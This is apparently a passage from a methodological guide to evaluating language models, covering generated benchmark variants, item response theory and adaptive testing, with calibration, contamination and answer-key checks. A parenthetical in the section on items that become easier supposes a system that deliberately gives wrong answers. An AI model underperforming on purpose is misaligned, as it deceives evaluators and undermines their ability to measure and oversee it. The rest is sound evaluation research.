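They first collect 200 correct answers to variants of a template and record the model's internal activity as it writes them. When the model answers a new variant, they measure how far its activity is from that of the correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to GSM-Symbolic problems are farther away than its right answers in 80% of pairs. The search then changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 variants with the greatest distances and repeats this for 15 rounds.

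After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B typically failed every variant the search had kept. Across all the variants the search tried, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower than on the original questions, compared with 2.2% lower for the same number of random variants. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy dropped least under the search, by 2.3%.

Mondorf and colleagues say that the search captures robustness more accurately than random sampling does, but it would be better to say that the two measure different things. If a system fails 20 of a template's 1,000 variants, its average accuracy is 98%, and a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing none of the failures. A good search might find most of the 20 and produce a very low score, even though the system would fail only one in 50 variants in ordinary use. The search is worth running if a single failure would be serious, but the result depends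 on how extensive the search was. Reports should therefore give the number of rounds and variants, and a fair comparison of two systems requires the same search budget for both.

Searching for difficult variants also turns a procedural test into an adaptive one, but it doesn't remove the problem with large numbers. Mondorf and colleagues found that moderately difficult variants mostly led to small arithmetic errors, while the most difficult ones often led to severe failures. The search may partly be finding variants with harder arithmetic, so a large drop in score alone is not evidence of contamination or superficial reasoning.

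### Training on the generator

As the BeyondBench experiment showed, practice on a public generator raises scores even when the test uses a different seed. The benefits can also carry over to new templates, so keeping some templates out of training may not avoid the problem.

Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic variants that it had originally got wrong, then tested it on unseen templates. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of those variants, and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third. The new templates were still similar school maths problems, so these gains show only that the model got better at such problems.

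When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 variants with one added clause, the benefit didn't extend to slightly harder problems. The model improved a little on other problems with one added clause but got worse on problems with two. The researchers took this as a sign that more training data would not improve reasoning, but one small model is weak evidence for that. Stojanovski and colleagues, who trained models on Reasoning Gym's generators, did see gains on some outside maths benchmarks.

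How much practice on generated tasks improves performance on other tasks probably depends on the model, the tasks and the training method. To measure this, an evaluator needs tasks that the generator did not produce, such as the control tests that Spiesberger and colleagues recommend.

### What a program can pose and check

The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* come with complete rules, as generated tasks usually must for a program to check the answers. Much of the reasoning people do at work has no complete set of rules. They have to notice missing information, work out what a customer really wants, or decide whether an explanation is clear enough. A system could solve every puzzle a generator makes and still be poor at all of these.

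The scoring program can add requirements that aren't part of the task. In the GSM-Symbolic tests, a program searches the model's text for the final answer. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21%. It fell to 16% when the examples set out their solutions under headings. Many of the model's answers came back empty. An evaluator who had used only the format with headings might have concluded that the model was very poor at school maths.

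### Checking the generator before blaming the system

If the generated problems are supposed to match an existing test, the evaluator should compare the numbers in the two sets, including intermediate results, since two modest numbers can have a large product. Each template should be able to produce the question it came from. If the ranges still differ, the evaluator can compare only variants and originals with numbers of similar size, or give the system a calculator and see whether the gap in scores closes.

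As in BeyondBench, a program should solve every instance and estimate the length of a full answer before any system attempts it. The evaluator should then read a sample of failures, because "No solution exists", "I'll stop here" and a wrong move all score zero but mean very different things.

To support a claim about reasoning in general, the evaluator needs to hold back whole families of tasks. New seeds show a system hasn't just memorised the answers, and new templates show it can handle the same kind of problem in a different story. If the generator covers arithmetic, route planning and Sudoku, a developer might train on the first two while an outside evaluator keeps the Sudoku generator private. Even then, the developer may have trained on Sudoku from elsewhere.

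Finally, people should try a sample of the problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the scores of a schoolchild who understood the maths would not vary so much when only the names changed, but they didn't test any schoolchildren. If a few dozen had answered both the originals and the variants, their scores would have shown whether the variants were harder for people too. Their answers about Oliver's kiwis would also have shown whether the extra clause was confusing or the models had made a mistake.

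## Running an adaptive test that adjusts difficulty

In the fixed arithmetic test described earlier, the 20 problems with four or five steps were enough to find System A's limit, and the other 80 added nothing. Real systems have less clear limits, but many benchmark questions are far too easy or far too hard for the system answering them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined six safety benchmarks, one of which has 1,000 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. On that benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, so most of the prompts could hardly distinguish between those models.

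An adaptive test avoids this waste by concentrating on questions whose outcome is in doubt. This works only if somebody has already measured how hard each question is.

The method comes from human testing. The psychometrician Frederic Lord published *A Theory of Test Scores* in 1952 and a book on practical applications in 1980. David Weiss argued in 1982 that adaptive tests could make measurement better and more efficient, and Howard Wainer and colleagues wrote a textbook on computerized versions. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls adaptive testing the gold standard for high-stakes exams, such as nursing and medical licensing exams.

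### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The simplest version of item response theory, the one-parameter or Rasch model, has the same form as the mixed model for fixed tests described earlier. A system with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The system's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the gap between its ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. By convention, zero is the average ability in the group that took the items when the test was built, and one unit is about one standard deviation.

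The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

If an item's discrimination, a, is 1.5, a system one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 82% of the time, and a system one unit below solves it 18% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is only weak evidence of which system gave it. Discrimination also affects how much each answer counts toward the ability estimate. When two systems solve the same number of items on the same test, the Rasch model gives them the same estimate, while the two-parameter model gives a higher one to the system that solved the more discriminating items.

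The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter, c, the chance that even a very weak system gets the item right:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

For a question with four options, the guessing parameter c might be 0.25. A system whose ability equals the question's difficulty then has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, instead of 50%. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns against taking the name "guessing parameter" literally, because a weak language model may also get a question right by having memorised it or by favouring certain answers.

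The best model to use depends on the data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted all three models to eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so they rejected the Rasch model on all eight. Adding a guessing parameter was justified on one benchmark by one standard criterion and on none by a stricter one.

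### Why items near the system's ability tell most

If a strong system solves a very easy item, the evaluator learns almost nothing, because it was nearly certain to do so. Fisher information puts a number on this. It measures how much, on average, one answer narrows down the system's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a² × P × (1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the system has an even chance, so an item gives the most information when its difficulty equals the system's ability. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

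SE = 1 / √(total information).

An item with a discrimination of 1.5 provides information of 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 when its difficulty matches the system's ability. If the item is two units harder, the system has a 4.7% chance of solving it, and the information falls to 1.5² × 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.10. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of 1 / 0.3² = 11.1, which takes about 20 well-matched items or about 110 that are two units too hard.

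Discrimination matters even more, because it enters the formula as a square, but only at close range.

| Gap between ability and difficulty | a = 0.75 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Five items with a discrimination of 3 would be enough for a standard error of 0.3 if their difficulty exactly matched the system's ability. If their difficulty were two units away, they would be less useful than the least discriminating items in the table. Early in a test, when the ability estimate is still imprecise, the program risks choosing a highly discriminating item whose difficulty is far from the system's ability.

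Guessing makes every item less informative. If an item has a discrimination of 1.5 and its difficulty matches the system's ability, a guessing parameter of 0.25 lowers its information from 0.56 to 0.34. The evaluator then needs 33 such items instead of 20 to reach the same precision.

### Building the item bank

An item bank is a pool of items whose difficulty and other properties someone has estimated beforehand. To build one, the evaluator first collects answers to every item from many systems of varied ability. Li and colleagues had results from thousands of models on a public leaderboard. Hofmann and colleagues had only 102 models for Fluid Benchmarking, and left out fine-tuned and merged versions because clusters of near-copies could distort the estimates. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a study of coding agents, repeats a warning from earlier work that 30 systems are too few to estimate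 item properties well. It also follows that work's advice on how to check the estimates, which is to generate artificial answers from the fitted statistical model, fit the model again to those answers, and see whether it recovers the original properties.

The next step is to remove uninformative items. Li and colleagues dropped any item that more than 95% of models solved, and any item where the correlation between solving it and a model's total score was below 0.1. A negative correlation, where weak models do better on the item than strong ones, often points to a wrong answer key.

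Fitting the Rasch model can require little more than averaging each item's scores. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) sets an item's difficulty to log((1 − p) / p), where p is its average score across the calibration systems. An item that 80% of systems solve gets a difficulty of −1.4, and one that 20% solve gets 1.4.

Discrimination is harder to estimate. If an item happens to separate the stronger systems perfectly from the weaker ones, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. The usual remedy is a prior that treats extreme values as unlikely and so pulls the estimates towards ordinary ones. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), for example, uses a prior that keeps discriminations near 1.

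Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately and picked the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on the benchmark AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, the figures were 68% and 76%. Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to overestimated discrimination because they select the items with the highest estimates, including those that are high by chance.

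The evaluator also has to decide how many abilities the test measures. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability to six benchmarks, Amber-6.7B's estimated ability rose during training even though the model became less truthful. The fit emphasised the truthfulness items that followed the general trend, so the researchers fitted each benchmark separately instead. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three distinct abilities in the safety data. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a single "safety" score would have combined a strength with a weakness.

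Finally, the evaluator checks whether the fitted model reproduces the pattern of answers. One measure is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where values below 0.05 are considered good and values up to 0.08 acceptable. The evaluator should also check that items are independent of each other once ability is taken into account, because questions about the same passage often aren't.

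Calibration takes far more resources than a single adaptive test. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method's savings offset its calibration only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset.

### The test, one item at a time

Li and colleagues call their system ATLAS. Its procedure is short enough to set out in full:

```
ability = 0
give the item whose difficulty is closest to 0
re-estimate ability

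repeat
    compute the information of every unused item
        at the current ability
    choose one of the five most informative at random
    give it to the system and score the answer
    re-estimate ability from all the answers so far
    SE = 1 / sqrt(total information of the items given)
until (30 or more items given and SE <= 0.1)
      or 500 items given

report ability and SE
```

Choosing randomly among five items keeps the test from relying too heavily on a few types of question. The minimum of 30 items makes it less likely that lucky answers end the test early, and the maximum of 500 limits the cost.

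In a simulated test of how the estimate settles, the bank has an item at every tenth of a unit of difficulty, all items have a discrimination of 1.5, and the program always gives the most informative one. Before the first answer, the evaluator assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which counts as one unit of information. Without this assumption, a single right answer would make the estimate infinite, because a right answer always becomes more likely as ability rises.

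The first item has difficulty 0, and the system gets it right. The most probable ability now satisfies θ = 1.5 × (1 − P), which gives θ = 0.49. At that ability, P is 0.675, so the item carries 2.25 × 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.49 units of information. Adding the one unit from the starting assumption gives 1.49, and the standard error is 1 / √1.49 = 0.82.

| Item | Difficulty | Answer | Ability estimate | Standard error |
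|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | right | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6 | right | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Each answer moves the estimate less than the one before, because the estimate is already based on more evidence. After five items the total information is about 3.7. To reach a standard error of 0.3, the test would need another 7.4 units of information, or about 14 more well-matched items.

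As in the adaptive arithmetic test, the share of right answers is not a useful score. To report a familiar percentage, the evaluator can estimate how the system would have done on the whole bank:

estimated accuracy = (right answers + sum of P over the unused items) / number of items in the bank.

Suppose a system answers 20 items from a bank of 1,000 and gets 10 right, and a fitted model gives it an average 70% chance of answering each of the other 980 correctly. Its estimated accuracy is (10 + 686) / 1,000, or 69.6%. Because 686 of those 696 correct answers are predicted, the estimate's reliability depends on how well the model predicts.

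When the aim is to rank several systems, a test need not run until every score reaches a fixed standard error, since there is little point in precisely measuring a system that is obviously the weakest. Balkır and colleagues stop when every neighbouring pair in the ranking is clearly separated or the budget runs out, and report any unseparated pairs as ties. They tested this on tasks such as summarising and translating, where answers get a score between 0 and 1. With a budget equivalent to 20 items per model, 99% of the orderings that the method was confident about were correct. But it called 51% of pairs ties, when only 26% were ties on the full data.

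### ATLAS on 5,600 items

Li and colleagues applied ATLAS to five benchmarks, using more than 3,000 models for each. They estimated each item's properties from about 90% of the models and tested ATLAS on the rest. One benchmark was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description and had 5,600 items after filtering. With a target standard error of 0.1, ATLAS used 41 items per model on average. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 items by an average of 0.157 units, compared with 0.240 for 100 items chosen at random.

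If the standard error really were at the target of 0.1, the average difference should be about 0.08. It was larger, partly because Li and colleagues used different statistical methods for the short tests and the full bank. When they used the same method for both, the difference on HellaSwag fell to 0.087. On GSM8K and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, it was still about 0.14, so the reported standard errors there were probably too small for many models. With looser targets of 0.2 and 0.3, the HellaSwag tests averaged 30 items, the minimum allowed, so the target hardly affected their length.

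The savings also depend on what the evaluator wants to know. ATLAS estimated a model's percentage score on HellaSwag to within 2.0 points on average, slightly better than an estimate from 100 random items. On GSM8K, it was off by 3.9 points after 70 items, while an estimate from 100 random items was off by 2.6.

The three-parameter model fitted the data reasonably well, with RMSEA values from 0.044 on GSM8K to 0.069 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A two-parameter version did worse on TruthfulQA. On WinoGrande, the two-parameter version was more accurate but needed 198 items instead of 70.

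Li and colleagues also compared rankings by ability with rankings by accuracy. The two measures correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag, but 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved by more than ten places. Ten places is a small move in a list of more than 3,000. However, two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first had solved more of the hard items, which counted for more because they were also more discriminating.

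To see whether such changes were just noise, the researchers split each benchmark at random into two halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the two rankings correlated at 0.94 by accuracy and 0.98 by ability. Rankings on GSM8K correlated with those on a separate set of elementary maths questions at 0.50 by accuracy and 0.74 by ability. This is good evidence that the ability scale captures something more general than the raw score, but it is not evidence for adaptive selection, because these rankings used all the available items.

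### Following models through training

Hofmann and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two effects. Developers test a language model repeatedly during training, and an item that is too hard at the beginning may be too easy by the end. The researchers took six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters and tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each on six benchmarks. They compared accuracy on random items, ability estimated from random items, and ability estimated from adaptively chosen items.

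They measured validity by comparing a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests the same ability. They measured variance by adding up the sizes of the rises and falls in a model's score during training and dividing the total by the net change. This ratio is about 1 for a steady climb and much higher for a jagged line. Lower is better in both halves of the table.

| Method | Rank gap, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Variation, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
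|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, switching from accuracy to ability reduced the rank gap by 6.3, and adaptive selection reduced it by another 1.9. The ability scale reduced variation by 2.0, while adaptive selection reduced it by 11.7. An evaluator who mainly wants scores that carry over to other tests can therefore get most of the benefit by rescoring a random sample on the ability scale. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model improved from one day to the next has more reason to use an adaptive test.

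The exact size of the reduction in variation may be unreliable. Accuracy on the full benchmarks had an average variation of 23.8, more than twice the figure for 500 random items, even though more items should make scores steadier. The measure divides by a model's net change, so a few training runs with almost no net progress may dominate the average. It is more certain that adaptive testing reduces variation, because with 100 items it had the lowest variation on all six benchmarks.

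Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled items. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, a random test of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while an adaptive one contained 0.01. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, so the rule rarely selects them.

The number of items an adaptive test needs can change as a model trains. Hofmann and colleagues tested one model on HellaSwag until the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed-length test would have been too long for some versions of the model or too short for others.

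### How much of the saving comes from adapting

Any short test saves items, whether or not it is adaptive, but reports of adaptive tests often emphasise how few items they use. The adaptive medical test by Zheng and colleagues draws on a bank of 2,815 unpublished multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exam for medical students. The item properties came from the answers of more than 40,000 students. The test stopped when the standard error fell to about 0.32. For 38 language models, it used an average of 37 items and cut the average running time from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes.

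In a simulation with the same bank, the adaptive rule needed 58 items to reach this standard error, and random selection needed 89. Random selection alone would therefore have saved 97% of the items. Adapting saved about a third of the remaining 89, which is a useful but much smaller gain. Adapting could save little more with this bank because most items had similar difficulties, close to zero, and similar discriminations, close to 1.

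The real test was shortest for middling models and longest for the best. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 23 items and OpenAI's o1 needed 73. The hardest question in the bank has a difficulty of 1.44, while o1's ability was about 2.3, so no item matched it well.

Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.988 between the adaptive and full-bank estimates, and the same ranking of all 38 models. The identical ranking is hard to believe, because many neighbouring models differed by less than 0.05 on the full bank, and with a standard error of 0.32 some of them should have swapped places. An error in preparing the results seems more likely than chance, and it could also have raised the correlation.

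A carefully chosen fixed subset can perform nearly as well as an adaptive test. Spagliardi and colleagues found that adaptive selection could cut the cost of ranking models on safety benchmarks by 80% to 99.9%, compared with 80% to 99.8% for fixed sets of informative items. Balkır and colleagues measured agreement with the full ranking on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Adaptive tests averaged 0.75, fixed subsets 0.71 and random items 0.62. The advantage of adaptive tests over fixed subsets was clearer for models from families absent from the calibration data, at 0.76 against 0.63. On TruthfulQA, the fixed subset ranked those models in roughly reverse order.

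*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares the options for evaluating a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's 519-question benchmark takes about three hours to run. The paper uses 287 earlier runs to estimate the item properties and 287 later runs to test each method. The figures below are average errors in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

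| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.41 | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset, spread across difficulties | 3.28 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, Rasch model | 6.46 | 2.92 | 1.37 |

With 50 questions, the Rasch version was worse than choosing questions at random. It picks questions from a narrow band of difficulty and uses the Rasch model to predict the rest, so a weakness in that model causes more error when the test is short. The most accurate adaptive method was a version that models several abilities and lets discrimination vary between questions, with an error of 1.97 points at 100 questions and 1.03 at 200.

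She and Lin nevertheless chose the fixed subsets for everyday use. Their software runs questions in parallel, which isn't possible in an adaptive test because each question depends on the previous answer. A fixed subset also lets developers see the workload in advance and compare two versions of the agent question by question. Much of that comparison would be lost with an adaptive test, since the two versions may answer mostly different questions. In ATLAS, two models' tests typically shared only 11% to 24% of their items.

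## When an adaptive score cannot be trusted

Suppose two systems each take a 20-item adaptive test and each gets 10 items right. The first system's items have an average difficulty of −1 and the second's average 2, so under the Rasch model their abilities are roughly −1 and 2. Adaptive selection pushes the percentage correct towards 50% for weak and strong systems alike, so reporting only that percentage would hide the difference in ability.

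Only the item difficulties separate the two systems, and those come from a fitted statistical model. If the model overstates the difficulty of every item near a system's level by 0.5, the system's estimated ability will be 0.5 too high. The standard error doesn't reflect this error, because the usual formula treats the difficulties as exact.

An adaptive test also tends to hide errors in its statistical model. According to that model, a system with an ability of 1 should fail an item of difficulty −3 less than 2% of the time, so three failures on ten such items would be strong evidence that something is wrong. But the test rarely gives a system items that are so easy for it. Evaluators can look for such errors by adding some random items from the whole bank, leaving them out of the score, and checking whether the system solves about as many as the model predicts.

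### One number for several abilities

Most adaptive tests assume that a single ability explains a system's answers to every item. Suppose a maths bank mixes algebra and geometry, and a system has an ability of 1.5 in algebra and −0.5 in geometry. Its overall estimate will fall between the two, depending on how many items of each kind the program chooses. If another system gets a different mix, the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

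To check for this, the evaluator can estimate ability separately from the algebra answers and the geometry answers. If the estimates are 1.5 and −0.5, each with a standard error of 0.4, the gap is 3.5 times its own standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator should then run a separate test for each subject, or at least fix the share of items from each.

The problem is probably worse among the strongest systems. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, studied how the scores of 295 language models on 12 benchmarks vary together. The paper summarises the correlations as an effective number of dimensions,

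(λ₁ + … + λ₁₂)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₂²),

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The result is 1 if all the benchmarks correlate perfectly and 12 if they are unrelated. It was 2.1 for all the models and 4.8 for the top half. Part of that rise is to be expected, because models with similar overall scores differ less in general ability, which weakens the correlations between benchmarks. But evaluators often want to compare models of similar overall ability, and for that purpose a single number leaves out more.

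### Items that depend on each other

Related questions, such as several about one passage, can make the reported standard error too small in an adaptive test, as in a fixed one. Suppose a test has four questions on each of five passages, and results within a passage have a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for ability. The variance of the estimate is then about 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times what the formula gives, so a reported standard error of 0.30 should be about 0.41. A test that stops when the reported standard error reaches a target will therefore stop too early.

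Psychometricians look for such dependence in the calibration data. For each system and item, they subtract the predicted chance of success from the actual result, which is 1 or 0. If these differences rise and fall together for two items across many systems, the items probably depend on each other. The evaluator can then use only one question from each passage or treat all the questions on a passage as a single item.

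Near-copies of one model cause similar trouble during calibration, so Hofmann and colleagues left them out. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated attempts can't make up for a shortage of distinct models. Asking one model the same question ten times reduces the noise in its result but doesn't add another model to the calibration data.

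### Items that become easier

The difficulty ratings in an item bank show how hard each item was for the systems used to calibrate it. If a later system has memorised some of the answers, those items are far easier for it than their ratings indicate. An adaptive test follows each remembered answer with a harder item, which the system may also have memorised.

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1.5 and the system has memorised a share m of the bank, spread evenly across difficulties. If P is its chance of solving an item it has not memorised, its overall chance of a correct answer is m + (1 − m)P. The ability estimate settles at the difficulty where this overall chance is 50%.

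| Share of bank memorised | Ability overestimated by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 40% | 1.07 |
| 50% or more | no limit |

With half the bank memorised, the estimate keeps climbing until the program runs out of harder items.

An evaluator can estimate the system's ability separately from public items and from unpublished items with the same calibrated difficulties. A clearly higher estimate from the public items suggests contamination. The evaluator can also recalibrate the bank with recent systems and look for items that have become easier relative to the rest. This won't reveal a change that affects every item equally, because lowering all difficulties and abilities by the same amount leaves every predicted chance of a correct answer unchanged. The evaluator therefore needs some private items to keep the scale fixed.

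Difficulty also depends on the test's set-up. Takayama and Shimizu combined results on the exam questions in MMLU from two leaderboards. One recorded the probability that a model gave to the right option, and the other recorded whether the model's answer was right. Estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two. An evaluator who changes the harness should therefore run a few systems under both versions before reusing the old difficulties. (No such check helps if a system deliberately gives wrong answers.)

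### Wrong answer keys

An item with a wrong answer key can look very hard. If only 10% of the calibration systems match the key, the Rasch formula gives it a difficulty of 2.2. The program will then give the item mainly to strong systems, which lose credit for answering correctly. Fluid Benchmarking mostly avoided such items because they discriminate poorly, but a test based on the Rasch model lacks that protection. Balkır and colleagues, who use a Rasch-type model, therefore remove any item on which weaker systems tend to do better than stronger ones.

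Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a more sensitive check. They add a fourth parameter, d, to the three-parameter model:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

Here d is the highest chance of matching the key that any system can reach, however able it is. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. With d = 1, stronger systems are more likely to match the key, and with d = 0 they are less likely. If the d = 0 version fits the answers better, the key is suspect.

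They applied this to nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Most of the items involve choosing the best of two or more responses. One is about business etiquette in Japan, and its answer key ranks a response claiming that women are expected to take the lead in meetings above one about hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

The method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 reviewed the keys with the help of other models' judgements and classified 81% of the flagged items as either wrong or too subjective to have a single right answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding the subjective ones, 95% had a wrong key.

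GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the calibration hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but models may share mistaken beliefs, in which case the method and the reviewer would be wrong about the same items. A much simpler check, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key, was right for 91.5% of its top 200 items. An evaluator without time to fit a four-parameter model can therefore get most of the benefit by reading the items that the best systems fail.

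Both checks need a good range of systems. The four-parameter method's precision on the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. The method can also flag a sound item if weak systems guess at random while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for people to review.

Wrong keys can also help expose contamination, because a system that works out its own answers should often disagree with them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, which scores other models' responses, usually for training. On the preference benchmarks it agreed with 78% of the suspect keys, while comparable models agreed with 38%. It may have seen the benchmark items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the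 training data aren't public.

### Systems beyond the calibrated range

If none of the systems used for calibration solved an item, their answers can't show how hard it is, and the Rasch formula gives it infinite difficulty. The item might be slightly too hard for the best of those systems, or impossible because its answer key is wrong. Evaluators often drop such items, so the hardest items left in the bank have difficulties close to the ability of the strongest calibration system.

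New systems are often too strong for an item bank to measure precisely. Suppose the hardest items in a bank have a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. A system with an ability of 3.5 solves 95% of them, and a much better one with an ability of 4.5 solves 99%. On 20 such items they would average 19.1 and 19.8 right answers, and one error in the answer key could cancel the difference. If a system gets everything right, its estimated ability depends heavily on what the evaluator assumed about abilities before the test.

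*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes making new items whenever those in the bank become too easy for a system. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, searches for items that the system passes about half the time. One of the method's four categories tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

To build the bank for this category, the researchers collected 823 writing tasks and 83 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a limit on length. They made 500 items by adding up to three random constraints to a task. Nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters each attempted every item 40 times, producing 180,000 answers. The researchers kept the 183 items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and fitted the Rasch model to the results. The nine models' abilities ranged from −1.25 to 0.96.

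A new model first takes an ordinary adaptive test on these 183 items. If its estimated ability is outside the range of the nine reference models, a search program starts making items for it:

1. The program picks a task and some constraints, and combines them into an item.
2. The new model attempts the item several times, which gives a pass rate p.
3. The item earns a score of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is 1 if the model passes half the time and 0 if it always passes or always fails.
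4. The program makes tasks and constraints that have scored well more likely in later rounds. It also tends to add more constraints after an easy item and fewer after a hard one.
5. After the search has found about 50 suitable items, the nine reference models attempt each of them 40 times. Their pass rates place the new items on the existing difficulty scale.

The search generally worked as intended on the reference models. Stronger models received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97, although the average predicted pass rate on a model's own items ranged from 35% to 56%.

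Wang and colleagues then tried the whole procedure on five models from other families. Only one, Falcon-H1R-7B, was outside the range for instruction following, with an estimated ability of 1.38 on the original bank. Adding 49 new items raised the estimate to 1.76. Combining the new items with only the original items used in the adaptive test gave 1.99. The reported standard errors were about 0.03 and 0.04, far too small to explain the gap of 0.23 between the last two estimates, especially since both use the same new items. The standard errors were again calculated as if the item difficulties were exact. Nobody has an independent measure of Falcon's ability, so it isn't clear which of the three estimates is most accurate.

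### What nine reference models can support

To see how much the scale depends on any one reference model, Wang and colleagues removed each in turn and refitted the difficulties. In the instruction-following category, the order of the items hardly changed, and the removed model's ability moved by at most 0.045. The difficulties of individual items moved more, typically by 0.12, and about one shift in twenty was larger than 0.5. Across the four categories, the typical shifts were roughly three times as large as chance would produce if the Rasch model were correct. The 40 attempts per item can't fix this because they all come from the same nine models, which is the reason Takayama and Shimizu give.

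The nine models also belong to only four families, and removing one model leaves eight much like the original group. A panel of quite different models might order the items differently.

The method is more seriously limited for much stronger systems. Suppose a frontier system has an ability of 6 on this scale, and the search finds items of difficulty 6 for it. The best reference model, with an ability of 0.96, would pass such an item 0.6% of the time and would most likely fail all 40 attempts. The panel's results then can't distinguish a difficulty of 6 from one of 10, which is the problem the new items were meant to solve. The method can extend the scale some way beyond the panel, as it did for Falcon, but going much further requires stronger reference models. The five models in the test had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the test provides no evidence about frontier systems.

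### Reproducing a ranking and measuring an ability

Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know how the full benchmark would rank several systems. Balkır and colleagues claim only that their adaptive method can estimate this ranking. They use the ability estimates to rank the systems, and say that whether a benchmark reflects real ability is a separate question.

The method handles scores between 0 and 1 by assuming that the expected score, μ, follows the Rasch curve and that the score's variance is kμ(1 − μ), where k describes how noisy the scoring is.

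One of the scores is ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's word sequences overlap with those of a reference summary. A system could score well by imitating the wording of the references without writing the most useful summaries. An adaptive test that perfectly reproduced the full ranking would have the same fault.

The results for ROUGE-L on biomedical summaries also show that a good ranking doesn't require a good statistical model. The adaptive ranking agreed with the full one better here than on any other combination of dataset and score, at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the formula for the variance fitted so badly that assuming the same variance at every score level would have been more accurate. The distances between systems and the standard errors can be wrong even when the order is right.

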